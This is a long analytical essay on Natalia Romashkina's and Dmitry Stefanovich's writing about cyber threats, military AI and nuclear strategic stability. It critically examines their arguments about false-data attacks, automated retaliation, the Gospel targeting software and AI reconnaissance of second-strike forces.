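# Natalia Romashkina's views on military artificial intelligence and nuclear deterrence

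## Romashkina's account of strategic stability and cyber threats

Natalia Romashkina is a Russian political scientist who writes on information security, arms control and nuclear deterrence. She works at the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. She heads its Group of Information Security Problems, whose staff list has two names, hers and Victor Mizin's. The group studies hostile uses of information and communication technologies (ICT), a broad Russian term for computing and communications, which she also uses to cover psychological influence on the public. Romashkina first wrote about artificial intelligence as one topic within this field, and her remarks on it are hard to understand without knowing her views on cyber attack and nuclear war.

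### Deterrence, warning and time

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A government will not attack a nuclear rival if it expects enough of the rival's weapons to survive and do unacceptable damage in return. The weapons that can do this, called second-strike forces, are mainly missiles on submarines and mobile land launchers. They guard against a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. If such a strike began to look feasible, both governments would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, one to destroy its rival's weapons and the other to avoid losing its own.

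Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Each side therefore also depends on an early-warning system of satellites, radars and computers that detects missile attacks, and on nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which leaders direct the forces. Both have to work very fast, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less. Detecting the launch, checking the signal and passing on orders use up part of that time, so a president may have only minutes to decide. A president who waits for the first explosions could lose the missiles in silos, whose positions the enemy knows, but launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war by mistake.

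Russia and the United States accept this risk and keep many of their land-based missiles ready to launch. Dmitry Stefanovich, a colleague of Romashkina's at IMEMO, explains the reasoning in a section he wrote for their joint monograph, *Information Technologies and International Security* (Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich, 2023). He calls high readiness the best option for both countries because it guarantees retaliation, and he thinks their leaders consider this guarantee more important than the threat of an accidental launch. He also concedes that high readiness makes any weakness in the command systems more serious, including any that a cyber attack could exploit.

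### Her definition of strategic stability

During the Cold War, specialists used "strategic stability" to describe relations between nuclear powers in which neither side had an incentive to strike first. Romashkina thinks this idea is as relevant as ever, but too narrow for a world with more nuclear powers and new kinds of weapons. In a 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, she defined strategic stability more broadly as the absence of large-scale war, in a military and political system whose framework holds "even under continuous disturbance" for a defined period. She traces this definition to her 2008 book, *Strategic Stability in the Modern System of International Relations*.

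In her section of the 2023 monograph, Romashkina describes stability in any field much as an engineer would, as a system's ability to keep its structure and return to equilibrium after a shock. The system she considers is the whole set of military powers, whereas Cold War theorists mostly looked at one pair. She calls the shocks destabilizing factors, and they include new weapons and the collapse of treaties. Stability also depends on the period considered, since a system that could absorb ten years of such shocks might not absorb fifty.

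Accidents show the practical difference between the definitions. Suppose that neither Moscow nor Washington sees any advantage in striking first, but one side's warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Relations are stable in the Cold War sense but may not be in Romashkina's, because a war could start anyway. The wider definition suits a writer whose main worry is corrupted information, but it makes stability much harder to assess. Analysts can compare two arsenals and estimate whether a first strike would bring an advantage. Under the wider definition, they must estimate whether a whole system of states would stay at peace for a set number of years under every kind of disturbance. A long peace is weak evidence of such stability, because a fragile system can also avoid war by luck.

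Romashkina wants the powers to agree on criteria for assessing strategic stability, above all quantitative ones. Officials talk about "maintaining" or "strengthening" stability, but she thinks professionals should talk about ensuring a necessary and sufficient level of it. Nobody can tell whether a level is sufficient without a way to assess it. Russia and the United States discussed such criteria until the 1990s, when, by her account, Washington stopped seeing the need.

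However, the 2019 article contains no scale, formula or threshold, and it is not obvious what data could be used to set one, because there has been no war between nuclear superpowers from which to estimate a frequency. Agreed criteria could still be useful if they were only a list of deployments and practices that all the governments regard as dangerous.

### The 2019 article and the claim about ICT

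Most of the article concerns eleven features of the present system that she regards as new. Several are political, such as a growing number of local wars, the rise of China outside the disarmament process, the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles to more states, and doctrines that lower the threshold for nuclear use while formally strengthening deterrence. She also lists the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

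Romashkina also points to weapons that could upset the balance between attack and retaliation. American missile defences make it harder for a rival to plan a retaliatory strike with confidence. Precise conventional missiles create what she calls a hypothetical threat of a disarming strike, and low-yield nuclear warheads make limited nuclear use more likely. When a state puts nuclear and conventional warheads on the same platforms, an enemy may mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one. Anti-satellite weapons could disable part of an early-warning system, which she ranks among the most serious threats.

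She adds a psychological factor to the eleven. She writes that Western societies and elites no longer fear nuclear war, and that more people believe a small one can be fought and won. She offers no survey or other data for this, and her 2023 version no longer limits the claim to the West.

She writes that all the destabilizing factors on the list "are due to the development of ICTs", then makes the weaker claim that the destructive use of ICT enhances each of the other factors. She worries that warheads, delivery vehicles, guidance and command systems increasingly depend on complex software, and that any of them can become a target. She cites expert estimates that more than 30 states have offensive cyber weapons, and adds that the attacker may also be a criminal group or a lone hacker, which makes the damage hard to predict. She also points to growing interest in "left of launch" methods,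 which would block an enemy's missiles by cyber means before they take off. Her gravest concern is an erroneous authorized launch, one ordered by those entitled to order it but on the basis of false information.

The sweeping version is wrong about the causes of many items on Romashkina's own list. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because the Bush administration wanted defences that the treaty forbade. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that broke it. Both were political decisions, and she does not discuss the reasons for either. China's weight in the world has mainly economic roots. Low-yield warheads result from weapon design and targeting policy, and both superpowers built them during the Cold War. ICT is linked to perhaps a third of the list, namely precision missiles, missile defences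 and modern anti-satellite weapons, which all need good sensors and fast data processing.

The weaker claim is easier to defend. A missile that may carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead is ambiguous even without a cyberattack, but it becomes more dangerous if the defenders also doubt their own sensors. The loss of treaties also becomes more dangerous, because inspections and data exchanges would have given each side a second source of information. But the effect must be much larger for some factors than for others, and Romashkina does not try to rank them.

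By 2023 she had moved to the weaker claim. In her section of the monograph, she writes that the possibility of using ICT destructively "aggravates" all the destabilizing factors, and she drops the statement about origins. The book's introduction likewise treats ICT as complicating and deepening older problems, so the underlying principles of strategic stability need no fundamental change. She also became more careful about the worst case. In 2019 she had called the influence of ICT on decisions to use nuclear weapons the most serious existing threat, "not in theory but in fact". In 2023 she called the danger of a launch on false information the most serious threat, "though still unlikely". The two statements are compatible, since an unlikely event can still be the most serious threat, but the second is much clearer about likelihood.

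Romashkina discusses AI in a single paragraph near the end of the 2019 article. She writes that remote-controlled robotic strike weapons, military AI, machine learning, autonomous systems and automated decision-making exacerbate all the threats she has described, because they "may be subject to ICT attacks". She treats AI here as another target for attackers, and does not discuss whether an AI system might misread a situation without being attacked, or might rush the people who rely on it. She also mentions no benefits, though her later remarks on AI are more favourable. The 2023 section has almost the same sentence, again without an example.

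The argument is sound, because automation adds software, and software has flaws that an enemy can find. But a digital radio link or a new guidance computer also adds software, so in 2019 Romashkina had not yet given a reason to treat AI as a separate problem.

### Remedies and the Geneva talks

Her remedies follow the pattern of nuclear arms control. In the 2019 article, she wants Russia, the United States and China to agree on what strategic stability is, how dangerous ICT threats are and how to assess the probability of an attack, deliberate or not. She also wants them to agree on the likely response if one of them detects an ICT attack on its strategic nuclear forces. She sees this as the beginning of a deterrence policy for ICT. She also proposes an arms control regime that could include a ban on attacking certain targets, mainly military ones; limits on offensive capabilities or their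 renunciation; and a convention against harmful uses of ICT in the nuclear sphere.

She adds a reason for urgency in the 2023 monograph. If states come to believe that an enemy could disable their nuclear weapons through ICT, they might decide that the weapons are worth less and reduce them faster. She thinks they would be more likely to build better-protected systems, and that a new arms race would follow.

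Romashkina made a narrower proposal in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (2022), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that had been running talks between retired American and Russian officers. She argued that Moscow and Washington should work towards a document that politically obliges them to give up cyberattacks on each other's strategic control systems, to prevent an unintended nuclear exchange. The obligation would be political because a legal one was out of reach. She reported the Russian Foreign Ministry's view that binding agreements in this area were premature, and she admitted that the problems of verification "may seem insoluble". She still hoped for a compromise because, in her reading of history, shared vulnerability eventually leads rivals to one.

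A pledge against attack would not make the most alarming discovery, foreign code inside a nuclear command network, any less ambiguous. Stefanovich points out in the 2023 monograph that the same malware can serve for spying and for attack, so a defender who finds it cannot reliably tell what it is for. Nuclear powers are unlikely to stop spying on each other's command systems. Alexei Arbatov, a senior Russian arms control scholar, writes in the book's foreword that it is "hardly realistic" to count on specific agreements between states to limit hostile uses of ICT in the foreseeable future. The pledge would still have some value, because a government caught breaking it would suffer politically, and because drafting it would force both sides to say which systems they consider off limits.

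When Romashkina wrote, Russia and the United States at least had a forum for such a document. Presidents Biden and Putin had met in Geneva in June 2021 and started a dialogue on strategic stability. Officials held rounds in July and September and set up two working groups, one on the principles of future arms control and the other on capabilities with strategic effects. The two countries' security councils held separate consultations on cybersecurity. Romashkina complained that the Americans wanted to limit these to their own interests, above all ransomware. Russia also wanted to discuss attacks on military command systems.

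American officials described the channel in similar terms, though without her view of their motives. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (January 2022), the official called it an experts group on ransomware and welcomed Russia's arrests of hackers, including a person responsible for the attack on the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network.

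The war in Ukraine ended both sets of talks. Russia began its full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022, and within two days the United States had paused the strategic stability dialogue, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Dialogue Remains Paused as Putin Wields Nuclear Threats* (2022). Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said in July 2022 that Washington had to suspend the talks because of the invasion. The cyber channel also closed soon after the invasion. Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council said that the White House had withdrawn just after Moscow sent proposals for protecting both countries' critical infrastructure, according to the Russian state news agency TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity* (April 2022).

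In the 2023 monograph, Romashkina says that the United States "unilaterally withdrew from cyber agreements" of 2021 and used what she calls Russia's special military operation as a pretext. Both governments agree that Washington broke off the contacts but disagree about why. The timing supports the American explanation, at least for the strategic stability dialogue, because the two sides had met as recently as January and the pause came within two days of the invasion. Romashkina offers no evidence that Washington already wanted to end the contacts. "Agreements" is also a strong word for what her own 2022 paper described as consultations and a few practical results against hackers.

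She continued to write about the subject. IMEMO's *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the “International Affairs” magazine* lists her August 2024 article, "Resuming the Dialogue on Strategic Stability". In May 2026, however, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov declared the strategic stability dialogue "closed" unless Washington significantly changed its position, Aris (2026) reported in *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*.

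## AI in early warning and nuclear command in the IMEMO monograph

Romashkina wrote a single paragraph about AI in 2019. The monograph she published with Stefanovich and Alexey Markov, a professor of information security at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, covers it in more detail, but Stefanovich wrote those pages. The monograph, *International Security, Strategic Stability and Information Technologies*, came out in Russian in 2020 and in English in 2023. According to the imprint page, Romashkina wrote the first chapter and section 4.1, on strategic stability. Markov wrote about software security and about tracing cyberattacks to their source. Stefanovich also wrote about supercomputers and, in section 4.2, about nuclear deterrence.

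They fill about three of the book's 111 pages. The reviewer in *Book Review*, published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, praised the book's attention to cyber threats against strategic weapons and did not mention AI. Romashkina does share responsibility for the book's conclusion, which the imprint page credits to no single author. The conclusion lists "artificial intelligence", in quotation marks, among the six factors that most affect how vulnerable nuclear forces are to ICT attack. The others are links to public networks, the geography of combat duty, hardware components, operators' qualifications and the "human factor".

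### Romashkina's three problems

In her own section, Romashkina names three problems that ICT creates for strategic stability. One is that cyber weapons could disable nuclear weapons, which she expects to cause an arms race. Another is whether states will use nuclear threats to deter cyberattacks on their armed forces and infrastructure, a question she considers "purely theoretical" so far.

Stefanovich's section gives reasons to doubt that. He quotes Russia's 2020 principles of nuclear deterrence, which allow for nuclear use after an attack on critical state or military sites if the damage would undermine a nuclear response. He reports a wide consensus among Russian experts that such attacks include cyberattacks. He also quotes the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which has a similar passage about attacks on command and warning systems.

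The problem that worries her most is the erroneous authorized launch, unlikely as she thought it by 2023. Engineers have had to guard against mistaken launches since the first missiles, she writes, and they face the task again with each new design and each round of tests. The probability never reaches zero, and both superpowers have had technical failures and human errors that could have provoked a launch. She thinks the problem becomes more critical as nuclear forces move to digital communications. She describes three ways in which ICT could cause such a launch:

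- The early-warning system reports enemy missile launches that have not happened.
- An attacker breaks into communications at the command posts of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces and creates the conditions for a mistaken order.
- An attacker breaks directly into the electronic systems for nuclear command and control.

In the first case, everyone in the chain of command may act correctly on wrong facts. The two kinds of intrusion can have the same effect if the attacker alters what commanders see. But an attacker who gets that far might also forge the launch order. If missile crews obeyed it, the launch would strictly be unauthorized. Romashkina does not separate the cases, although they need different defences. Authentication codes can stop a forged order but not a genuine one from a deceived president.

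She also thinks ICT shortens the "escalation ladder", the series of steps by which a dispute grows into nuclear war. A government that fears losing its military systems to a cyberattack has less reason to look for alternatives to force, and damaged communications make it harder to signal restraint. Commanders may stop trusting their own systems. The attacker may think it can win without retaliation, and a third party could disguise its attack as the work of one of the rivals. This is plausible, but Romashkina illustrates it with two diagrams of the stages of war and gives no example of a crisis in which it happened.

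### The false-data attack

Stefanovich is more specific about methods. He distinguishes five types of attack on nuclear forces:

1. malware that arrives through a network;
2. malware that arrives on a physical device, which an agent brings in or swaps for one that operators use;
3. electronic warfare, such as jamming;
4. flaws that someone plants in hardware or software before delivery;
5. deception of the sensors that supply early warning, combat control and decision-support systems.

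He thinks network malware could hardly reach missile units unless somebody broke the rules and connected a workstation, because the units are cut off from public networks. Infected devices are a real danger to all nuclear forces, though less so to submarines, bombers and mobile launchers on patrol. Once these leave their bases, electronic warfare becomes the greater threat.

The fifth type, the false-data attack, may not require a break-in, because a sensor working as designed can still pick up false signals from the enemy. Stefanovich gives an early example from the late 1940s, a proposed defence against atomic bombs in which a ground transmitter would confuse the bomb's radar altimeter, so that the bomb went off at the wrong moment or failed.

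Ordinary cyber defences can miss this kind of deception. Romashkina recommends quantum cryptography, which lets the users of a channel detect an eavesdropper. It could protect the link between a radar and a command post, but it would not stop a deceived radar from sending a false report over that link. In her 2022 paper, she described a Russian exercise in which a simulated enemy tried to distort and replace messages on secret military channels. The operators blocked the channel by hand and switched to backup wire and satellite links. They could do so because they knew about the attack, but operators would not know about a successful deception.

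Stefanovich identifies two kinds of AI system that false data could target. An early-warning system that automatically analyses information from many sources could misjudge the situation and prompt the wrong response. Logistics software could take weapons out of service, depriving a state of part of its nuclear capability without a shot being fired. In a 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich described a neural network that Russian researchers had already developed to predict how long parts of missile systems would last. They confirmed that it worked in a full-scale experiment on air conditioners. With false readings, a system of this kind might retire sound missiles or keep faulty ones on duty.

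### AI as an adviser

In the monograph, Stefanovich nevertheless calls early warning a critical area for AI, with threat assessment and damage prediction as the main tasks. Software could estimate the scale of an attack, its source and its possible purpose, and help prepare a suitable response. If the leaders decided to retaliate, it could help move forces out of the way of incoming missiles and improve the plan for the return strike. Merging data from several sources in real time would also give commanders a better picture of events.

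The same merging makes a false-data attack more damaging, because a single false input can now affect the threat assessment, the damage forecast and the recommended response. Stefanovich also worries that, even without an attack, officers may come to form their judgements solely from what the automated system proposes. A human still assesses the situation, decides and uses the weapons, but always under the "powerful influence" of machine data.

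He had made this argument in the 2019 article, where he called the prospect "much more threatening", apparently compared with the automatic launch system he had just discussed. He repeated much of the article in a chapter for Topychkanov's *Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The point is a good one, because a government can truthfully say that a human makes every nuclear decision and still have a system in which the human adds nothing. But in these works Stefanovich cites no experiment or incident in which officers deferred to a machine. He gave an example later, in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025), where he noted that people often approve what AI-assisted systems suggest and named Lavender, the software Israel used to designate targets in Gaza. This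 is only partial evidence for the nuclear case, because officers who approve many targets may slip into routine, whereas a nuclear warning is rare and frightening, and some people become more sceptical when the stakes are so high. In the same article, he called for governments to disclose some information about how they use decision-support systems in early warning.

### A hypothetical false warning

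In an example invented for this report, two nuclear powers are in a crisis. An attacker feeds false infrared images into the data from one side's warning satellites, so that forty missiles seem to be rising from the other side's territory. Fusion software, which combines satellite data with radar and intelligence reports, matches the images to the rival's recent mobilization. Within two minutes it reports an attack with 96 percent confidence, forecasts the loss of most missile silos and recommends a retaliation plan. The president has about ten minutes to decide whether to approve it.

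The software has not malfunctioned. Its confidence reflects how closely the data resemble an attack, and the attacker designed them to resemble one.

Radar offers the first chance to stop the process. According to RAND, an American research organization, Russia and the United States have traditionally used both satellites and radar to detect launches, which screens out errors that affect only one of them. Real missiles would come into radar view some minutes after launch, so if the radars detect nothing by then, the operators have strong grounds to reject the warning.

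In another 2019 article, Stefanovich himself relied on this safeguard. He thought it highly improbable that a government would retaliate on evidence from only one subsystem, or that every part of the warning system would malfunction or be hacked and give the same false information. He added that a military crisis would increase the danger of a hasty decision.

Fusion software can weaken the safeguard if all the sensors depend on it. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of fooling the satellites and an independent 1 percent chance of fooling the radars, the chance of fooling both is 1 in 10,000. But if both sets of data reach the officers only through one program, which the attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of corrupting, the risk is at least 1 in 200, or fifty times as high. A separate radar display that bypasses the program would remove most of the added risk.

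The duty officer is the next safeguard. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received satellite warnings of five American missiles. He doubted them because he thought nobody would start a war with so few and because Soviet radar detected nothing, according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022). He put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50 and reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could compare the warning with the radar and with his own idea of how a war would begin. A clever attacker would not stop at five missiles, and an officer who sees only "96 percent" and a recommended plan has much less information for judging the warning.

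The president can still ask what each sensor shows, call the other leader or refuse to act, but has little time to do so. In 1995, when Boris Yeltsin was president, a rocket caused an alarm in Moscow. The Russians realized their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. AI that analysed the data faster could give a president more time to check it, unless the military used the time saved to set an earlier deadline.

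### Launch readiness and delegated authority

The deadline applies only to a government that wants to be able to launch before enemy warheads arrive. Dvorkin (2015) distinguishes a first strike, a launch on warning and a retaliatory strike after an attack, and sees no reason to think current strategies have abandoned any of them. Stefanovich defends high readiness but notes that Russia and the United States are investing heavily in forces that could survive an attack and retaliate later. The more a president can rely on those forces, the safer it is to wait to find out whether a warning is real.

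Cyber threats create another dilemma, over who may order a launch. Leaders who fear that an attack could cut them off from their forces can delegate launch authority to lower commanders in advance. Stefanovich discusses this mainly for nuclear powers other than Russia and the United States. But an officer with this authority might react to a false alarm or misunderstand the situation, and Stefanovich argues that the danger grows in proportion to the number of officers authorized to launch.

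That is roughly right if the officers err independently. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one of ten errs is close to 1 in 100. Officers who all see the same false picture do not err independently, so each additional one adds less risk. But Stefanovich does not mention that delegation also makes a launch harder to prevent. A sceptical president with sole authority to order a launch can prevent it, but if ten commanders are authorized, all ten have to be sceptical.

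Automated retaliation would remove even that protection. Stefanovich considers a fully automated retaliatory strike technically feasible. He thinks a government might well hand launch authority to autonomous systems if strategic stability deteriorated quickly, and that ICT threats would then carry "completely apocalyptic risks". Russia's Perimetr system, known in the West as Dead Hand, is a possible basis for such a strike. It uses signal rockets as an additional channel for launch orders. In his chapter for Topychkanov, Stefanovich wrote that humans remained in the decision-making loop at all times, but that elements of a fully automated process might already be in place. He gave American intermediate-range missiles in Europe as an example of what could revive the idea of delegating authority to Perimetr.

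Such a system is meant to assure retaliation even if the leaders are dead, so it might deter a surprise attack. It could also let a nervous president wait, knowing that retaliation would follow anyway. But an attacker using false data to trigger a launch would no longer have to deceive a person.

Stefanovich, however, points out that fear of cyberattack gives states a reason to protect their command networks better, which generally helps strategic stability. Romashkina is more pessimistic in the section just before his, where she describes better-protected nuclear systems as part of a coming arms race. Both can be right, because he is referring to more secure command networks, which threaten nobody, while she has in mind a new generation of missiles, which is a threat.

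However, his practical advice on protection is hard to combine with AI. He defends the old-fashioned storage media that journalists often mock, and recommends domestic equipment and software that is as incompatible as possible with international standards. But fusion software needs many connected sources in formats it can read. He does not say how a military that wants both should decide which connections are worth the risk.

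The joint conclusion proposes that governments agree on lists of critical nuclear infrastructure and treat any attempt to interfere with it through ICT as an attempted disarming strike, "with appropriate consequences". The lists could discourage careless spying. But Markov warns in his section that identifying the source of a cyberattack is highly subjective and uncertain. A rule that equates intrusion with a disarming strike would make a false-flag operation far more dangerous, and the conclusion does not address this.

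### AI on board nuclear weapons

Stefanovich also expects AI to be useful in the weapons themselves. Image analysis could identify and locate targets and find their weak points, which would help planners decide how many warheads to use. On-board guidance could make a warhead more accurate and its path harder to predict. It is especially attractive for hypersonic gliders, because the plasma that forms around them in flight interferes with external control. "Smart" decoys could help real warheads get past missile defences. He expects defenders to respond with ways of deceiving smart warheads, and the competition to continue indefinitely.

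In his 2019 article, Stefanovich reasoned from the Russian Foreign Ministry's view that strategic stability rests on assured retaliation, and thought that more accurate and survivable weapons would probably strengthen it. The monograph's pages on AI omit this judgement. By 2025 he held that new technologies could not be called strictly stabilizing or destabilizing, since much depended on how states used them and how their rivals responded. The later position is more convincing, because greater accuracy helps a state planning a first strike as well as one that is retaliating.

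He is most worried about weapons that operate alone for long periods. His main example in the monograph is an underwater drone, which he calls Poseidon in other articles and which some sources say could carry a megaton-class warhead. Hostile cyber interference could send it out of control, and he names false information as the key threat to both autonomous nuclear carriers and automated retaliation. Rival drones might also meet by accident, and he admits that it is hard to predict how "nuclear robots" would behave.

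He proposed covering such encounters through additions to international conventions and bilateral agreements on preventing incidents. The Soviet Union and the United States signed such an agreement for their navies in 1972, but it relied on captains who could signal to each other and turn away. A drone deep under water may be unable to receive an order to signal or turn away.

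## The 2026 assessment of autonomous weapons and second-strike forces

Stefanovich alone wrote the monograph's pages on AI, but Romashkina later wrote about the subject with him. IMEMO lists an article they wrote together on AI and war, published in a Moscow journal in 2025. Their fifteen-page chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Military Affairs* (2026) followed in the collection *Strategic Review 2025*. Neither signed any part of it separately, so both are responsible for all of it. Much of the chapter is a catalogue of drones, robots and command software, with the argument interspersed.

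### Weapons with less human control

They begin by saying that, in theory, removing complete human control over a combat system reduces the effect of mistakes and frees soldiers for other tasks, but also brings threats and ethical problems. They do not say which mistakes they mean. A machine could prevent mistakes like a tired gunner misreading a radar screen. But machines also make errors, and every copy of the same software shares them, whereas many gunners will rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

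Strictly speaking, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after it is activated. Several systems in the catalogue do not fit this definition. Romashkina and Stefanovich themselves describe two of the ground vehicles, the American MUTT and the THeMIS that Germany sends to Ukraine, as remote-controlled.

Their examples do show why armies move from remote control to autonomy. An operator can't control a drone once the enemy jams its radio link, so designers want it to finish its mission or return by itself. Ukraine puts a small computer called Skynode S in its drones for this reason. According to its maker, Auterion, computer vision lets the drones keep working when they lose satellite navigation and radio targeting. Autonomy can therefore spread where jamming is heavy, even if no government has decided that machines should choose targets.

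Drone swarms add to the pressure. Each drone follows simple rules and shares information with the others, and together they behave in complex ways. The American military tested a swarm of 103 small drones in 2016, and Romashkina and Stefanovich write that dozens of countries now develop or use such weapons. Nobody can steer a thousand drones one by one, so people instead choose the area, time and type of target. Their latest example, Iran's launch of dozens of armed drones at Israel in June 2025, is weaker because drones can fly at the same time without coordinating as a swarm.

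### The Gospel in Gaza

Their main example of what can go wrong is the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), software the Israeli army uses to identify targets in Gaza. It is a decision-support system, since it recommends targets and the commander on duty decides whether to strike. They guess it uses satellite and drone images, phone and radio traffic, vehicle movements, and information about the homes and relatives of suspected militants. Citing open sources, they write that it holds data on 30,000 to 40,000 people.

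They report that the Gospel identifies 3,000 to 15,000 targets a month, and they mention doubts that people can properly analyse so many or judge the risk to civilians. They do not calculate how much time a reviewer would have, but over a 30-day month, a single reviewer working round the clock would have about 14 minutes per target at the lower figure and about 3 at the higher.

An army can employ more reviewers. To spend an hour on every target at the higher figure, it would need about 21 on duty at all times, which is feasible for a large army. The time spent on each target therefore depends on how many reviewers the commanders assign and how soon they want to strike, as well as on the speed of the software.

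The range is uncertain, and Romashkina and Stefanovich attribute it only to "various sources". Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, has spoken of 100 targets a day, or 3,000 a month. The higher figure in the range matches the number of targets the Israeli army said it attacked in the first five weeks of the war, and the software may not have proposed all of them.

They make a clearer mistake with the death toll. They dispute the Israeli army's claim that the system takes civilian casualties into account, writing that, according to Gaza's health ministry, more than 50,000 civilians had died there by May 2025. But the headline of the TASS report they cite gives a toll of more than 52,500 dead, without calling them civilians, and the ministry's total does not separate civilians from fighters.

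They concede that Israel does not rely on the Gospel alone, so even a correct civilian death toll for the whole war would not show how many people died in strikes that the software recommended. It also would not show how many would have died if officers had chosen the targets by hand. The reviewer's workload is better evidence because it bears directly on whether the human check works.

They conclude that the legitimacy of such systems, including under humanitarian law, is highly questionable, especially while AI still malfunctions so often. They apply this scrutiny only to Israel, and describe the tasks of Russian drones and ground robots without asking how the machines affect civilians.

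### How AI could expose nuclear forces

At the strategic level, Romashkina and Stefanovich think the greatest threat may come from AI-aided reconnaissance that finds targets in real time. Mobile launchers and submarines survive because the enemy does not know where they are. Large constellations of small satellites can photograph the same territory repeatedly, producing far more images than human analysts could study, and AI could search those images for launchers.

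Either Romashkina or Stefanovich could have written the passage on satellites in the joint chapter, since both had written about the subject before. In *Satellite Control Systems Using Artificial Intelligence*, Romashkina (2023) discussed AI as a tool for managing satellite constellations and processing their images, and called the size and quality of a country's constellation one of the most important indicators of its influence. In a conference paper from the same year, *Satellite Information Technologies in a Crisis*, she linked the military use of satellites in wartime to a higher risk of escalation. Stefanovich published an article in 2020 on the space infrastructure for a first strike against nuclear forces.

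They argue that reconnaissance becomes truly destabilizing only if the attacker also has weapons that can quickly reach the most remote areas where submarines, bombers and land-based missiles operate. Suppose a mobile launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just after a satellite photographs it. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile takes only five minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow both areas, as would new coordinates sent to the missile in flight.

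An attacker can also save time by starting close to the target. Two attacks in 2025 persuaded them that drones make this practical. On June 1, Ukraine launched drones from trucks near Russian air bases and hit long-range bombers. Later that month, Israel attacked Iranian missile and nuclear sites, partly with drones that its agents had hidden inside Iran.

These attacks are limited evidence about second-strike forces. The Russian bombers stood in the open at well-known airfields, and parked bombers are the easiest part of a nuclear force to destroy. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither attack suggests that a drone could find a submarine at sea or a launcher hidden in a forest. The attacks are also weak evidence about AI, since Romashkina and Stefanovich describe the weapons as remotely controlled. But Ukraine showed that a country without nuclear weapons can damage part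 of a nuclear power's strategic forces deep inside that power's territory.

A disarming strike would have to destroy almost all of an opponent's second-strike forces. Suppose an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and the outcomes were independent. On average five launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 percent.

They think it is theoretically possible to build hypersonic missiles that deliver autonomous loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target. This is the most worrying weapon they mention, though it does not exist yet. The missile would shorten the flight, and the drones could search for a launcher that had moved. AI would be essential because an operator thousands of kilometres away could easily lose contact with the drones.

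### How AI could protect nuclear forces

Romashkina and Stefanovich think that AI also makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed. By combining intelligence from all available sources, it could make a surprise attack much harder to prepare in secret. It could plan patrol routes that minimize threats to aircraft, mobile launchers and submarines. Autonomous command systems could deliver launch orders "under any strategic conditions", and guidance software could help the surviving weapons get past missile defences.

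The case for better intelligence is weaker than the case for route planning. Better intelligence should uncover covert operations like the Ukrainian raid, yet Russia failed to stop that raid, and the 2026 assessment does not discuss why. With route planning, a commander who knows when satellites will pass overhead can move launchers between passes. However, very large constellations may leave few gaps, and an enemy with similar software could predict an optimized route unless the planners added some randomness.

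They do not say how much an "autonomous" command system would do by itself. They describe an American project for conventional forces in which software would automatically build a new network of command posts after an attack destroyed some of the old ones. A nuclear version that only relayed orders would raise few objections. One that could also conclude that the leaders were dead and act on it would be close to the automated retaliation that alarmed Stefanovich in the monograph.

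Missile defence makes the overall effect harder to judge. The 2026 assessment reports that the United States expects AI to coordinate the sensors, launchers and interceptors of Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. It describes this as help for the defender, but Romashkina's 2019 list of destabilizing factors included American missile defences.

In the preceding chapter of the same collection, *New U.S. Missile Defense Project*, Alexander Ermakov argues that Russia and China could overload space-based interceptors with a massive salvo. A retaliatory salvo could do this only if enough missiles survived a first strike. Better reconnaissance and better missile defences are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone. Romashkina and Stefanovich do not consider the combination.

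They also do not say whether AI helps the attacker or the defender more. The defender has the easier task, because a few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack. But a government cannot be sure how well an enemy is tracking its forces, so it may assume the worst. In his 2025 article on disruptive technologies, Stefanovich wrote that the perceived scale of a threat is crucial to whether a technology stabilizes or destabilizes. His example was American missile defences, which prompted Russia to develop new delivery vehicles. Washington then cited those vehicles to justify developing its own arsenal.

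### Hypersonic weapons and decision time

AI could also leave leaders less time to think. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the possible sources of nuclear risk. Romashkina and Stefanovich attribute the loss of decision time to hypersonic weapons and present AI as a way to regain some of it.

They point out that hypersonic weapons generally fly more slowly than traditional long-range ballistic missiles. The defender still loses time because it probably detects hypersonic weapons later and takes longer to work out where they are going. A ballistic missile climbs far above the atmosphere and follows a predictable curve. At an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, it is above the horizon for a ground radar about 3,700 kilometres away. The curve of the Earth hides a hypersonic glider at 50 kilometres until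 it comes within about 800 kilometres of the radar.

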